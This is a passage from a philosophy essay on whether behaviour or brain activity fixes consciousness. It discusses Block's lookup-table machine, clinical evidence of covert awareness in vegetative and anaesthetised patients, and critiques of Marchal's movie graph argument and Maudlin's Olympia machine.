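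The practical objection still helps someone who gives up the claim about concepts and says only that, given the actual laws of nature, everything with a person's dispositions has a person's experience. A table of 10^120 paths is not a counterexample to that claim if no such table can exist. Block replies that the limits on storage belong to physics and not to psychology, so the machine could exist in a world with the same psychological laws as ours. A simpler difficulty is that if the claim holds only because every feasible way of producing the behaviour involves the right sort of inner process, then consciousness depends on the inner process, and behaviour is just a reliable sign of it.

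Another reply is that the machine's conversation does show intelligence, but the intelligence belongs to its makers. Block agrees. If the machine produces a clever pun, the programmers can say that their colleague Jones thought of it. Critics worried that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of any genuinely intelligent machine would also belong to the people who made it. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would think of its own puns, and its intelligence would not belong to its makers, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents.

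The machine's processing is too simple for it to count as intelligent, whether or not anyone did the thinking beforehand. A behaviourist might appeal to the machine's makers and argue that sensible talk always leads back to a mind somewhere, as the film leads back to Bogart. But Block points out that the machine could come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no makers, and would be just as unintelligent.

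The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the dispositional view by amending it to say that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. According to Block, Dennett raised this amendment at a conference in 1978, in response to an earlier version of the paper. In the example above, each extra turn of the conversation multiplies the storage the machine needs by a million, whereas a person can talk for another minute without needing a larger brain.

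Block answers that anyone who accepts the amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, his machine may count as intelligent in short conversations. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may fail, since our own methods may only postpone it. His first answer seems decisive against pure behaviourism, because on the amended view two systems with identical dispositions can differ in intelligence. But Dennett keeps much of what made behaviourism attractive, because he places only one very general condition on what happens inside.

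Block tries to show that even this is too generous. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. The computer solves the same equations over and over, which avoids a combinatorial explosion, but Block thinks it mimics your philosophising without doing any of its own. He admits that he has only sketched the argument. It will not persuade a computationalist who would accept the doctor's offer to emulate every atom of the brain, so the lookup table remains the better counterexample.

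### Patients who are conscious without showing it

Some patients have experiences that their behaviour does not reveal. In 2006 Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state, with no outward sign of awareness, five months after a severe brain injury. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that each task produced its own pattern of increased blood flow, similar to the pattern in healthy volunteers. Doctors now call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

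Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it in 353 adults at six centres. Trained staff gave each patient a standard bedside examination. Within a week of that examination, each patient also received instructions, such as to imagine opening and closing a hand, during fMRI or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Of the 241 patients who had not followed commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) did so on at least one of the brain tests.

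Those 241 included 101 patients whose behaviour already suggested some consciousness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The other 140 were in a coma or a vegetative state, and 28 of them (20%) responded. The 20% figure is more relevant to whether someone can be conscious without any outward sign.

Both percentages are uncertain. The rate ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and patients who survive long enough to reach a specialist centre may not be typical. The tests also miss many people. Among 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on a brain test, perhaps because the test requires minutes of sustained attention.

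Tests for covert command-following can also give false positives. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* notes that one widely cited EEG result depended on treating trials within the same block as independent. It also reports running published analyses on recordings from patients who had received no study command, so any positive result had to be false. False positives matter for the figures of Bodien and colleagues, who counted a patient as responding if either of two tests was positive. Among bedside-unresponsive patients, 36 of the 79 who had both tests responded (46%), against 24 of the 162 who had only one (15%). A second test gives a conscious patient another chance to respond, but it also adds another chance of a false positive.

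Similar cases occur in surgery, where patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so a patient who was awake could not say so. The isolated forearm technique, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, lets such a patient respond. *General Anesthesia* explains that the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the anaesthetist can ask the patient to squeeze a hand.

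In a meta-analysis of 22 studies cited in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point while they were going under or during anaesthesia. Rates were lower in studies that tested patients only shortly after intubation (the insertion of a breathing tube). *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) tested 260 adults, and a trade-press summary from Becker's ASC gives the rate in its title, *4.6% of patients under general anesthesia may remain conscious*. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11%) responded.

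The researchers in the second study also read out nonsense statements as a control. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, but four responded only to the nonsense, so some of the movements were probably not answers, though others evidently were. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), nearly half of those who followed commands also signalled that they were in pain, and nobody remembered the commands afterwards. It is unclear how closely this state resembles ordinary waking life. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* notes that patients in these studies do not move spontaneously to alert the staff, as a fully alert person in pain surely would.

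Some people under anaesthesia have experiences while unaware of the room. For *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers interviewed volunteers after a period of unresponsiveness. Four of 11 people on propofol, 15 of 18 on dexmedetomidine and 5 of 11 on sevoflurane reported dreams or similar experiences. These groups are small, and some volunteers may have dreamt while waking up. But *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, which covers anaesthesia and sleep, also reports that most unresponsive subjects were having experiences.

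All these cases count against the bolder version of the claim, since two patients can lie equally still while one follows every word and the other is aware of nothing. But the cases do not refute the cautious version. A patient who would squeeze the anaesthetist's hand on request differs in her dispositions from an unconscious patient, even if nobody asks her. Similarly, an anaesthetised dreamer might describe his dream if someone woke him.

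Owen's patient is harder to classify, because no question would have made her move. But the request to imagine tennis changed her brain activity, and if we count that as a response, her dispositions were different too. If we don't, she still seems to have had a capacity in Block's sense, since she would presumably have answered if surgeons could have restored the connection between her brain and her muscles. None of these patients threatens the view that experience supervenes on the brain. A counterexample would be two patients whose brains were doing exactly the same thing while only one was conscious.

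### Behaviour as evidence

Behaviour can be excellent evidence of consciousness without fixing it, just as a rash is evidence of measles. The anaesthetist who feels a patient squeeze her hand learns about the patient's mind from behaviour. How much a sign tells us depends on how likely it would be if the system were not conscious:

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign if conscious) / P(sign if not conscious)

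An unconscious patient is unlikely to squeeze at the right moment, so the ratio is large. The nonsense statements tested how large. For the film the ratio is 1, because a projector would produce the same picture of grief whether or not the picture felt anything. The ratio is also 1 for Block's machine once we know how it works.

The absence of a sign of consciousness is weak evidence of unconsciousness when something, such as paralysis, could be blocking the sign. Brain measurements can also miss consciousness. *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* describes brain measures that failed to identify people who could respond to commands, even when they had received a paralysing drug but no anaesthetic.

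Behavioural signs of consciousness are weaker evidence because they can be imitated. Block recalls that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. If a user mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

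Arguments in 2025 and 2026 about AI systems trained on human text raise the problem on a much larger scale. People have written a great deal about their pains, fears and inner lives, and a system that learns to continue such text will describe experiences fluently whether or not it has any. Those descriptions are then about as likely from a system without experience as from one with it, so the ratio is close to 1. They are therefore poor evidence for or against experience. Block's objection to lookup tables does not apply to a language model, which calculates replies to conversations that nobody wrote down in advance. Whether it calculates them in a way that produces experience is a question about its inner processes, which more conversation with it will not answer.

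## The movie graph argument: from a film of the face to a film of the brain

If behaviour does not determine consciousness, something inside the system must help determine it. Perhaps the simplest proposal is activity supervenience, the view that the physical activity in a brain during an experience determines that experience. Marchal devised the movie graph argument to show that a computationalist cannot accept this view. He imagines filming the workings of a conscious artificial brain, letting the brain fail, and projecting the film onto the broken parts. He argues that activity supervenience would then imply that the projected film is conscious.

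In mathematics, a graph is a network of points joined by lines. Here the points are the logic gates of the artificial brain. Marchal wrote the argument in French, as *l'argument du graphe filmé*, for a 1987 conference in Toulouse whose proceedings came out in 1988. In the thread that LizR started, he recalled that he had left it out of his talk because he had only 20 minutes. The philosopher Tim Maudlin published a similar argument in 1989, about a machine called Olympia. *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a commentary on Maudlin, notes that Marchal found his version independently. Marchal set the argument out in English in November 2008, in three posts to the Everything List, whose members questioned him at every step.

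### The two premises

The first premise is computationalism. In *MGA 1*, Marchal (2008) requires that a patient who accepts the doctor's artificial brain expect to survive because the device performs the right computation. A patient who expects God to move her soul into the device would also say yes, but her reason has nothing to do with computation. Marchal adds that the device's smallest parts, such as logic gates, receive signals but have no information about what sent them. If some part of a brain did need such information, the doctor should have copied the brain in finer detail.

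The other premise is activity supervenience, which ties an experience to the activity that occurs at the same time. Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives a natural reason to believe it, which is that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam had a toothache at 12:05 on Monday, we expect to explain it by what was going on then. If a machine repeats on Tuesday what Sam's brain did on Monday, the machine should have a toothache on Tuesday.

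Let A(x) be the activity of a system x over some period and E(x) its experience during that period. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An artificial brain that runs the right program is conscious.
2. If A(x) = A(y), then E(x) = E(y).
3. A film of the artificial brain, projected onto its broken parts, reproduces the brain's activity.
4. So the broken brain, with the film playing on it, has the original experience.
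5. But it is absurd that playing a film should produce an experience.

Marchal concludes that the first two claims cannot both be true. He said he was trying to refute only their combination, so his argument does not challenge someone who already rejects computationalism.

### Lucky Alice

Alice has had an artificial brain since early childhood, when she had an otherwise fatal tumour. At 3:17 one afternoon, during a mathematics exam, one of her logic gates breaks and fails to send a bit to the next gate. By chance, a particle from a cosmic explosion a billion years ago and a billion light years away hits the next gate and triggers it exactly as the missing bit would have done. Another particle then repairs the broken gate, and Alice solves her problem.

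Marchal next supposes that 2,440 gates break and that a lucky particle makes up for each. In the last version, every gate is broken for the whole exam, and lucky particles make up for them all. A final burst of particles repairs the student's brain, and she tells her mother that the problem was easy but that she had to watch out for a trap. Marchal asks whether she was a zombie during the exam.

If each of 2,440 missing bits had an even chance of being right, the odds against all of them being right by chance would be about 3 × 10^734 to one. But the argument only requires that this be possible.

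Marchal holds that anyone who accepts both premises must say that Alice was conscious. This follows from activity supervenience, because every gate did what it would have done in a working brain. Her brain does differ physically from a working one, since the rays are extra activity and the signals between gates are missing. Marchal replies that the activity is the same insofar as it serves to carry out the computation. Computationalism justifies ignoring the other differences.

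He also gives a reason that does not rely on activity supervenience. A gate responds the same way whether its signal came from another gate or from a distant explosion. He says that if the signal's source affected Alice's experience, her gates would need a kind of "prescience".

This reason is persuasive when one gate in a million fails, because all the others still receive and process the right signals. It is much weaker when every gate fails. Each gate may still react to the ray that hits it, but the result does not affect the next gate, which would have received its ray whatever the result had been. That no single gate can detect the change does not show that the change is unimportant, since no single neuron can detect that a man has fallen asleep either.

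Jason Resch, a member of the list, imagined Alice's gates scattered over a field, with no connections between them, and cosmic rays making each one fire as it would have fired in her head. He did not think the field would be conscious, because each gate would only be doing a trivial sum and nothing would combine the results. Marchal agreed about the field but said that Alice was different, because the rays repaired her gates "in a genuine way". It is hard to see what this difference could be once every gate has failed. Marchal said in his next post that the positions of the gates do not matter to the computation, so it should not matter whether they are in a skull or in a field.

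His better answer was that Resch's intuition was mostly right and would force a computationalist to give up materialism. On this view, the field serves the same purpose as the film does later in the argument, since activity supervenience implies that the field is conscious and hardly anyone believes that. But Resch's reason was that no information flowed from one gate to another. He was objecting to a lack of causal connections, which are physical. Someone who agrees with him has to give up activity supervenience but can still believe that physical facts determine consciousness.

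Kory Heath, another member, thought that even a materialist should deny that lucky Alice is conscious. If someone throws a ball at her head and she ducks, the rays make her duck, not the ball, and a scientist with the right instruments could discover this. Heath therefore called her neither conscious nor a zombie, since a zombie is supposed to match a conscious person in every test. But he saw a problem in saying when her experience would stop if her gates failed one at a time. She could not feel it fading, because nothing in her would behave any differently. He concluded that something was wrong with the combination of the two premises, though he did not know what.

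Marchal also asked his readers to change the rays so that Alice still passes the exam but is a zombie. Telmo Menezes proposed that the rays trigger only the output neurons, in the order that makes her hand write the right answers. Marchal accepted this solution and called this Alice a "lucky puppet". These rays carry the answers to the exam, but nothing in them corresponds to what went on in her brain.

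### The filmed dream

The second post, *MGA 2* (Marchal, 2008), no longer relies on luck. In it, Alice is asleep and dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Marchal chose a dream because a dreaming brain sends almost nothing to the muscles and takes in very little from outside, so the film of her brain does not have to include her surroundings.

Her brain has to be in a form that a camera can record, and he gets there in stages:

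1. The brain is a three-dimensional network of NOR gates. A NOR gate gives true only when both its inputs are false, and engineers can build any logic circuit from gates of this one kind.
2. Since only the connections matter to the computation, someone can flatten the network onto a plane. Some wires will then cross, but a small arrangement of NOR gates can do the job of a crossing.
3. Laser beams replace the wires, and the gates work by interference between beams.
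4. The network goes between two sheets of glass, in a special fluid. Whenever light falls on the line between two gates, the fluid produces a beam of the right colour in the right direction.
5. A technician saves the state of the network at the start of the dream, so that Alice can have exactly the same dream again, and a high-resolution camera films the network while she has it.

The fluid, which Marchal admits would be hard to make, is meant to let a picture of a beam produce a beam. Suppose that some gates fail during a later run of the dream, and a projector throws the film onto the glass at the right size and in time with the run. The light then supplies whatever the broken gates should have sent. The film does reliably what the cosmic rays did by chance. If Alice stayed conscious with the rays, she should stay conscious with the film, however many gates fail. When all of them have failed,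 Marchal says, we have "only a movie" of her brain activity.

The film shows that the argument did not depend on luck. An activity theorist who accepted that lucky Alice was conscious can hardly deny that Alice on the glass is conscious, since the states are the same and the source of the signals is less strange. But the film has the same weakness as the earlier case, because someone who thought that the connections between gates mattered will say that they are missing here too.

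Heath asked whether the light was supposed to trigger the gates or could just as well fall somewhere else. If the light sets off beams in the fluid, something on the glass goes through Alice's states. If the projector points at a blank wall, the wall only shows a picture of those states, and a picture of a gate that gives "true" is not obviously a gate that gives "true".

Menezes objected that Alice's dream might depend on the whole universe, perhaps through quantum entanglement, in which case nobody could film everything that mattered. Quentin Anciaux answered that a computation is finite, so if Alice's mind is a computation, it cannot depend on an infinite universe. He added that denying her mind is a computation would mean giving up computationalism. Menezes, who was playing devil's advocate, replied that even a finite computation might depend on some distant part of the universe that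 the camera had missed, though he did not believe that it did.

Heath offered a simpler version that avoids lasers and entanglement. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. Suppose a very large grid contains creatures that a computationalist would call conscious. A computer runs the grid, stores every state, and later copies the stored states back into the grid one after another without applying the rule. Heath thought that a computationalist could hardly call the second run conscious, since it amounts to flicking through a stack of printed pages. He then imagined a run in which half the cells follow the rule and half come from the store. Half of some creature's brain would then be computed and the other half copied, and he could not say what the creature would experience.

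Brent Meeker, who posted as "meekerdb" in LizR's later thread, doubted that copying made a difference. Even in the original run, he argued, the computer's processor changes all the cells, and they do not physically change one another, so it should not matter whether the processor applies a rule or looks up the result in a table. This is a fair point against anyone who imagines the cells acting on each other directly. But in the original run the processor reads a cell's neighbours before it computes the cell's next state, so a change in one cell would spread to others. When the processor copies states from the store, a change in one cell has no effect on later states.

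### Holes in the screen and the film

In the third post, *MGA 3*, Marchal (2008) argues that Alice's dream cannot depend on the projection. He relies on the principle that if a system does what it is supposed to do over some range of activity, and still does so after a change, the change makes no difference within that range. In one of his examples, a man called Claude uses only 990 of his computer's 1,000 processors, so he can throw away the other 10. Similarly, if Alice will not use three of her neurons during an exam, a surgeon can remove them beforehand without affecting her experience.

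He then applies the principle to the film. Nobody has to watch it. The screen is unnecessary too, because someone could cut a hole in it without affecting anything around the hole, and could enlarge the hole until no screen was left. The same is true of the film. Cutting a piece out of every frame leaves the rest of the picture as it was, because no part of a picture acts on any other part. By repeating the cut, we could remove the whole film, and Alice's dream would then depend on the projection of nothing.

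The principle does not support this last step. Claude can discard 10 processors because they do nothing, whereas every part of the film determines how much light passes through it at each moment. Cutting the film changes the light, and so changes the activity that is supposed to produce the dream. An activity theorist can therefore say that even the first cut damages the dream. Marchal's reasoning shows that the parts of the film have no effect on one another, and he remarks that his argument could be summed up this way. But that is the familiar causal difference between a film and a brain, and an activity theorist has already denied that it matters.

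### The stroboscope step

Marchal's other argument in the same post starts from the different ways people can show a film. One imaginary planet has no screens, so the frames themselves are as large as a cinema screen, and the film moves past the audience behind a stroboscope, a device that shows each frame for an instant. On another planet, only train passengers watch films. The frames stand in a line beside the railway, each with its own lamp, and the train moves fast enough for passengers to see the usual 24 frames a second. If each frame were a metre wide, the train would have to travel at 24 metres a second, or about 86 kilometres an hour, and a one-minute dream would take up 1.44 kilometres of track.

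We have already agreed that nobody has to watch Alice's film, so the train can be empty. An empty train has no effect on the film, so we can remove it. Marchal says the lamps are not needed either. Only a row of pictures in the dark remains. If Alice's dream still occurs, it depends on something in which nothing happens, which contradicts the claim that it depends on physical activity.

Standish retold this step in a message that Bruno Marchal (2015) answered. In Standish's version, someone takes the film out of the projector and lays it on a large table. An observer who runs along the table sees the frames in their original order, as if the film were playing. If the frames are 25 centimetres wide, a fairly fast runner at 6 metres a second would see 24 of them each second. Alice's dream would therefore depend on whether somebody was running, and would presumably stop if the runner stopped.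 In his later paper, Standish argues that moving a film past a still observer is equivalent to moving an observer past a still film, so if the film's motion matters, the observer's motion must matter as well.

Activity supervenience does not imply that Alice's experience depends on a stranger's jog, which would indeed be absurd. On the planet with the stroboscope, something happens to the film, because its frames pass one place in turn and the device shows them one by one. Beside the railway, every frame and lamp stays as it is, and the only sequence is in what a passenger sees. The two arrangements are equivalent for the audience, but Marchal has just said that the audience does not matter, so he cannot use this equivalence to show that the two involve the same activity. An activity theorist can say that the dream ended when the frames stopped moving past the stroboscope, and that someone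 running past the frames does not restart it.

The appeal to relative motion has a similar gap. A film moving past a lamp and a lamp moving past a film are the same process seen from two points of view, and in both, light shines through one frame after another onto Alice's network. If we replace the lamp and the network with a runner, that process no longer occurs from any point of view.

Abram Demski asked what would put the frames in order if nothing happened to them. Each frame contains whatever memories Alice has at that moment, and removing the earlier frames would not change those memories. He also pointed out that relativity has no single clock that divides the world into moments. Marchal admitted that this showed "a little weakness" in the argument, though he thought it would be funny and ad hoc to save materialism by concluding that relativity is false. Meeker traced the problem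 to the idea of frames. Brain processes are spread out in space, and nerve signals travel far more slowly than light, so a set of still frames may leave out something that a continuous process contains.

Kellett avoided the absurdity in another way. He said that only the states themselves matter, and that a still record of them would do as well as a moving one. He therefore had no objection to the row of pictures. But anyone who agrees with him has given up the idea that experience requires something to happen, and has therefore also given up activity supervenience as Marchal states it.

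### Kellett and the physical film

Marchal concludes that activity supervenience is false. In the message about the stroboscope, he said that his argument and Maudlin's revealed the same conflict, but that Maudlin was inclined to give up computationalism, whereas he preferred to give up materialism. Marchal (2009) argues that mechanism, his name for computationalism, can survive only if we associate consciousness with the "logical, immaterial" relations between states. A mind would then show itself through a brain, but the brain would not produce it.

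Kellett objected that this does not show matter to be redundant. When the projector takes over from Alice's gates, it performs the same function they did, and it is as physical as a brain. He saw no important difference between this and a doctor replacing a brain with a computer. The computer can cope with new inputs and the film cannot, but everyone has agreed for the sake of argument that the film reproduces this one experience perfectly. If someone removed the film as well, no experience would remain.

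Kellett is right to reject the claim that matter is redundant. Replacing one physical thing with another shows only that the first was not essential, which computationalists believed all along. But to keep both premises, he has to accept that the projector and the broken glass really do produce a dream about a caterpillar, and he does.

Anciaux agreed that computationalism allows many kinds of hardware, but he found it unacceptable that the two premises force us to attribute consciousness to a film and a set of broken gates, where no computation takes place. LizR asked whether the contradiction was exactly that we began by saying that computation produces consciousness and ended by saying that something else produces it too.

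If a film produced consciousness without computing, that would not yet contradict computationalism, which is only the claim that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. The film would be a second way of producing it, just as the existence of gas stoves does not contradict the claim that electric stoves boil water.

Marchal could close the gap by adding that computation is also *necessary* for consciousness. If the film does not compute, it is then not conscious, regardless of what we find absurd. But with this addition he hardly needs the Alice case, because Standish's programs with "or" and "and" already pass through the same states while performing different computations. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires a particular computation cannot also hold that activity alone fixes consciousness, since two systems can match in activity while only one performs that computation.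 This argument is sound, but the obvious remedy is to let consciousness depend on physical structure as well as activity, including the connections that make something a computation. Marchal hopes to block this remedy with Maudlin's Olympia, which concerns whether parts that do nothing can matter to consciousness.

Without the addition, the argument rests on the claim that a conscious recording is absurd. Standish, who had no opinion either way, saw this as its flaw. He agreed with Kellett that the film on the broken glass was not obviously absurd, and thought that the "intuition pump", a thought experiment that works by prompting a judgement, no longer worked by this stage. He also raised a doubt about when and where the dream occurs, specifically whether a replay adds an experience to the one Alice has already had. In his published paper he still finds a conflict between the premises, but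 only if there is a single universe rather than many.

Marchal answered Standish in LizR's thread by asking what it could mean for a recording to be conscious once we assume computationalism. He allowed that the idea "might be consistent", but thought it would lead to terrible difficulties, many of them about words. This concession is significant because a proof by contradiction must end in something impossible, and Marchal claims only that a conscious recording would be very awkward.

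### Meeker and the surrounding world

The second post ends with the question of whether someone who believes both premises should think that consciousness arises from the film. Meeker gave a different answer. He said yes, but added that the film only copies a pattern from Alice's life, in which she had learned about mushrooms and caterpillars, and that the pattern gets its meaning from the world outside her.

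By 2015 he had made this into an objection. When you say yes to the doctor, he argued, you assume you will wake up in the same surroundings with your new brain. You have not agreed that the brain would go on having the same thoughts with no world around it. One sequence of states might correspond to two different thoughts, just as the same equations can describe two different physical systems. To settle which thought, we would need to know the context, perhaps as far back as the evolution of the species. If that is right, the states on the glass do not by themselves determine that Alice is dreaming of a caterpillar.

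Marchal had anticipated this in 2008. He argued that if some part of the environment is necessary for Alice's experience, we can include that part in a "generalised brain" and film it too. If no computer could simulate that part, he argued, computationalism is already false. Meeker thought this was too hasty. He said that once the film includes a world, the result is no longer surprising, because it amounts to saying that a simulated world could contain people who are conscious of it.

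Anciaux defended the argument on the grounds that a program learns about the world only through its inputs. Suppose we record all the inputs to a conscious program during a conversation, then restart the program and feed it the recording. It receives exactly the same signals and goes through the same steps, so if it was conscious the first time, it is conscious the second time too. He added that the argument does not claim that the second run is conscious of *our* world.

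In Anciaux's case, the program still computes and only its inputs are recorded. The case makes it hard to believe that a mind stops being conscious when a recording replaces its surroundings. But it does not show that the mind's thoughts are still about the same things, since two situations can differ even if the program cannot tell them apart. Nor does it show that a recording of the program's own states would be conscious, which Marchal's argument requires.

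The objection from context is also weaker against this film than Meeker's later remarks suggest. The camera recorded a dream that Alice had after years of ordinary life, so the film has the causal connection to real mushrooms that Meeker thought was important in 2008. That connection provides the context if context can come from the past. If context instead requires contact with the world during the experience, Alice may not have had enough of it in the original dream either.

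### Where the argument borrows from Bogart

When LizR said it was unclear whether a recording could be conscious, Marchal answered with his example of James Bond, who is only a zombie on the screen. The phrase "only a movie" in the second post relies on the same judgement. Marchal does not mention Bogart, but the last step of the argument applies our judgement of films like *Casablanca* to the film of Alice's brain.

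The studio camera recorded light from Bogart's face, while the camera above the glass recorded the state of every gate. This difference matters in Marchal's own discussion of the exam, where he treats the puppet, which gets only the outputs right, quite differently from lucky Alice, whose gates are all in the right states.

| Case | What it reproduces | Marchal's verdict if both premises are true |
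|---|---|---|
| James Bond or Bogart on film | Look and sound | No experience |
| Puppet Alice | The signals that move her hand | No experience |
| Lucky Alice | The state of every gate | Conscious |
| The film projected onto Alice's broken gates | The state of every gate | Conscious, which he finds absurd |

A film of Bogart resembles the puppet, because both reproduce what an audience or an examiner would notice and leave out the rest. The film of the gates resembles lucky Alice. When Marchal appeals to James Bond, he uses a judgement about the cases in the first two rows of the table to argue against the case in the last.

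This weakens the appeal because an activity theorist can explain her verdict on the cinema. She says that the picture of Bogart feels nothing because the activity in his brain is missing. In Alice's case the brain activity is present, so her theory implies that the dream is too. The two verdicts are consistent, so the first gives her no reason to change the second.

None of this shows that Alice's film is conscious. Someone who denied that the film of Bogart was conscious because it cannot respond, or because no frame produces the next, can deny that Alice's film is conscious for the same reasons. The only positive argument that a dream occurs on the glass relies on activity supervenience, and the film gives someone who doubts that premise no reason to accept it.

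## Maudlin's Olympia: whether unused parts can matter

On any given occasion, many of a machine's connections carry no signal. Such connections can still affect what the machine computes, as two logic gates show. The gates perform the same operations as the "and" and "or" instructions in Standish's two programs, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Inputs | AND gives | OR gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
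| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a program sends the gate only (0,0) and (1,1) during a run, both kinds of gate produce the same outputs. With random inputs this soon becomes unlikely, because the two kinds differ on half of the possible inputs. The chance of avoiding those inputs 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. But if both inputs come from the same wire, they are always equal, so the outputs always match.

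The run leaves other possibilities open too. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to assign an output to each of the four pairs of inputs, and four of them fit what happened. Two are AND and OR, and the other two each copy one of the inputs, which a plain wire could do. A recording would also fit, since it could give the right outputs in the right order without receiving any inputs.

A system has counterfactual sensitivity if it would have gone through different states had its inputs or earlier states been different. The two gates are sensitive in different ways, and the recording is not sensitive at all. Computationalists have good reason to care about this property, because a program specifies what happens for every possible input, including those that never arrive. It is less obvious that an experience such as a toothache should depend on it.

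Comparing the gates cannot show whether idle parts matter, because the gates' activity may differ even when their outputs agree. We can build an AND gate from two switches on one wire, and an OR gate from two switches on parallel wires. When both inputs are 1, the current follows a single path in the AND gate but divides between two paths in the OR gate. To test whether idle parts matter, we need two machines that have the same activity throughout and differ only in what they would have done if their inputs had been different. Maudlin described such a pair in 1989.

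### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin's machines are Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into addresses, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and changes one address at a time. For each internal state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next. Maudlin assumes for the sake of argument, as a computationalist would, that some program running on some tape gives its machine a toothache. He asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?"

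Maudlin only wants to know how much has to *happen* when a machine runs a program. His argument does not rely on the oddness of the materials. He admits that he cannot understand how pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but he finds nerve impulses just as mysterious. He also does not object to a computer that performs one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces.

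The machine must pass through the right states, and its head must make the right changes to the tape. It must also be true that the machine would have done the right thing if the tape had been different. If each step reads a new address, 20 steps allow 2^20 different courses, or about a million, so we might expect all this unused capacity to require a lot of extra activity. Maudlin's construction avoids it:

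1. Start with Klara, a machine that runs the program. She can be of any kind, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Her tape is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty.
2. Rearrange the troughs so that they stand in the order in which Klara visits them during this run. If she visits one twice, install a second trough and join the two with a pipe so that they fill and empty together.
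3. Build an armature, a mechanical arm that travels once along the row. At each trough it fills, empties or leaves alone, exactly as Klara would have done.
4. Beside each trough, put a copy of Klara, with a block of wood in her gears that holds her in the state she would have reached by that step. Run a chain from the block to a float in the trough, already set at the level the water should have. The arm unlatches each float as it passes.

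The result is Olympia, named after the mechanical woman in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. If a trough holds the wrong amount of water, its float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while another chain stops the arm. If every trough holds the expected amount, no float moves and all the copies stay still. By Maudlin's count, a run of 1,000 steps needs only 1,002 copies because each copy can calculate what to do, whereas Block's lookup-table machine stores its replies and so grows enormously with each extra turn of conversation.

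By itself, the arm resembles the recording that replaced the gate. It would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so at most it computes a constant function, which gives the same result for every input. Once the copies are in place, Olympia would respond to any tape as Klara would, so by the usual test it runs Klara's program.

This last claim depends on how Maudlin defines Olympia's states. Olympia is in a given state if either a working copy of Klara is in that state, or the arm is passing the trough at which Klara would have been in it. His critics can object that this definition lets two very different physical conditions count as the same program state.

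### The contradiction

Maudlin argues that three claims cannot all be true:

- **Sufficiency.** Any machine that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache.
- **Necessity.** Nothing has the toothache unless it performs some nontrivial computation.
- **Activity supervenience.** Two systems with the same physical activity over some period have the same experience during it.

Maudlin openly states that a computationalist must treat computation as necessary for consciousness, and he explains why. If a mechanism that processes no information could have a toothache, then having a toothache could hardly consist in computation. Standish nevertheless describes the argument as resting on an unstated assumption that Olympia is too simple to be conscious.

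Now imagine a second set of blocks. Someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, touching nothing. If a chain ever pulled out the wood, the gears would jam on the metal, but on this tape no chain moves. Call Olympia O before this change and O′ after it, and write A for activity and E for experience, as before:

1. O runs the program, so E(O) = toothache.
2. O′ can only carry out the arm's fixed sequence, so E(O′) = none.
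3. The same things happen in both, so A(O) = A(O′).
4. Activity supervenience then requires that E(O) = E(O′), which contradicts the first two steps.

A computationalist must therefore accept one of two unattractive conclusions, either that an arm filling and emptying troughs in a fixed order has a toothache or that bits of metal that touch nothing can stop a toothache.

In another version, the chains slowly rust while Olympia repeats the run. Eventually they become too weak to pull out the blocks, although nobody pulls them and nothing else changes. The computationalist must say that the toothache stops at that point.

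Maudlin argues that the activity of O and O′ does not differ simply because they would have behaved differently in other circumstances. He gives the example of a pinball machine that always launches the ball in the same way. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, it still follows the same path for the same reasons. The boards with and without those pins would treat a different shot differently, but the same thing happens on both with this shot. He adds that if any difference we like may count as a difference in activity, even a dualist can accept activity supervenience, by calling every change in the soul a change in physical activity.

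The pinball example makes step 3 hard to deny.

### Maudlin's conclusion and Marchal's

Maudlin gives up sufficiency, whereas Bruno Marchal preferred to give up materialism. Marchal compares a working brain with a film that puts the same gates through the same states, while Maudlin compares Olympia with Olympia after someone has jammed her spare parts. The arm's movements are nothing like the turning of Klara's gears, so activity supervenience does not imply that the arm feels what Klara feels. Kellett, who thought that replaying a pattern of firings would reproduce an experience, could consistently deny that Olympia has ever had a toothache.

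Maudlin's conclusion is fairly modest, since he allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, and that running a certain program might be necessary for consciousness. Campero and colleagues, who list the problem of counterfactuals among 14 challenges, distinguish objections to computationalism from objections to consciousness in digital machines. Maudlin's argument is an objection only to computationalism.

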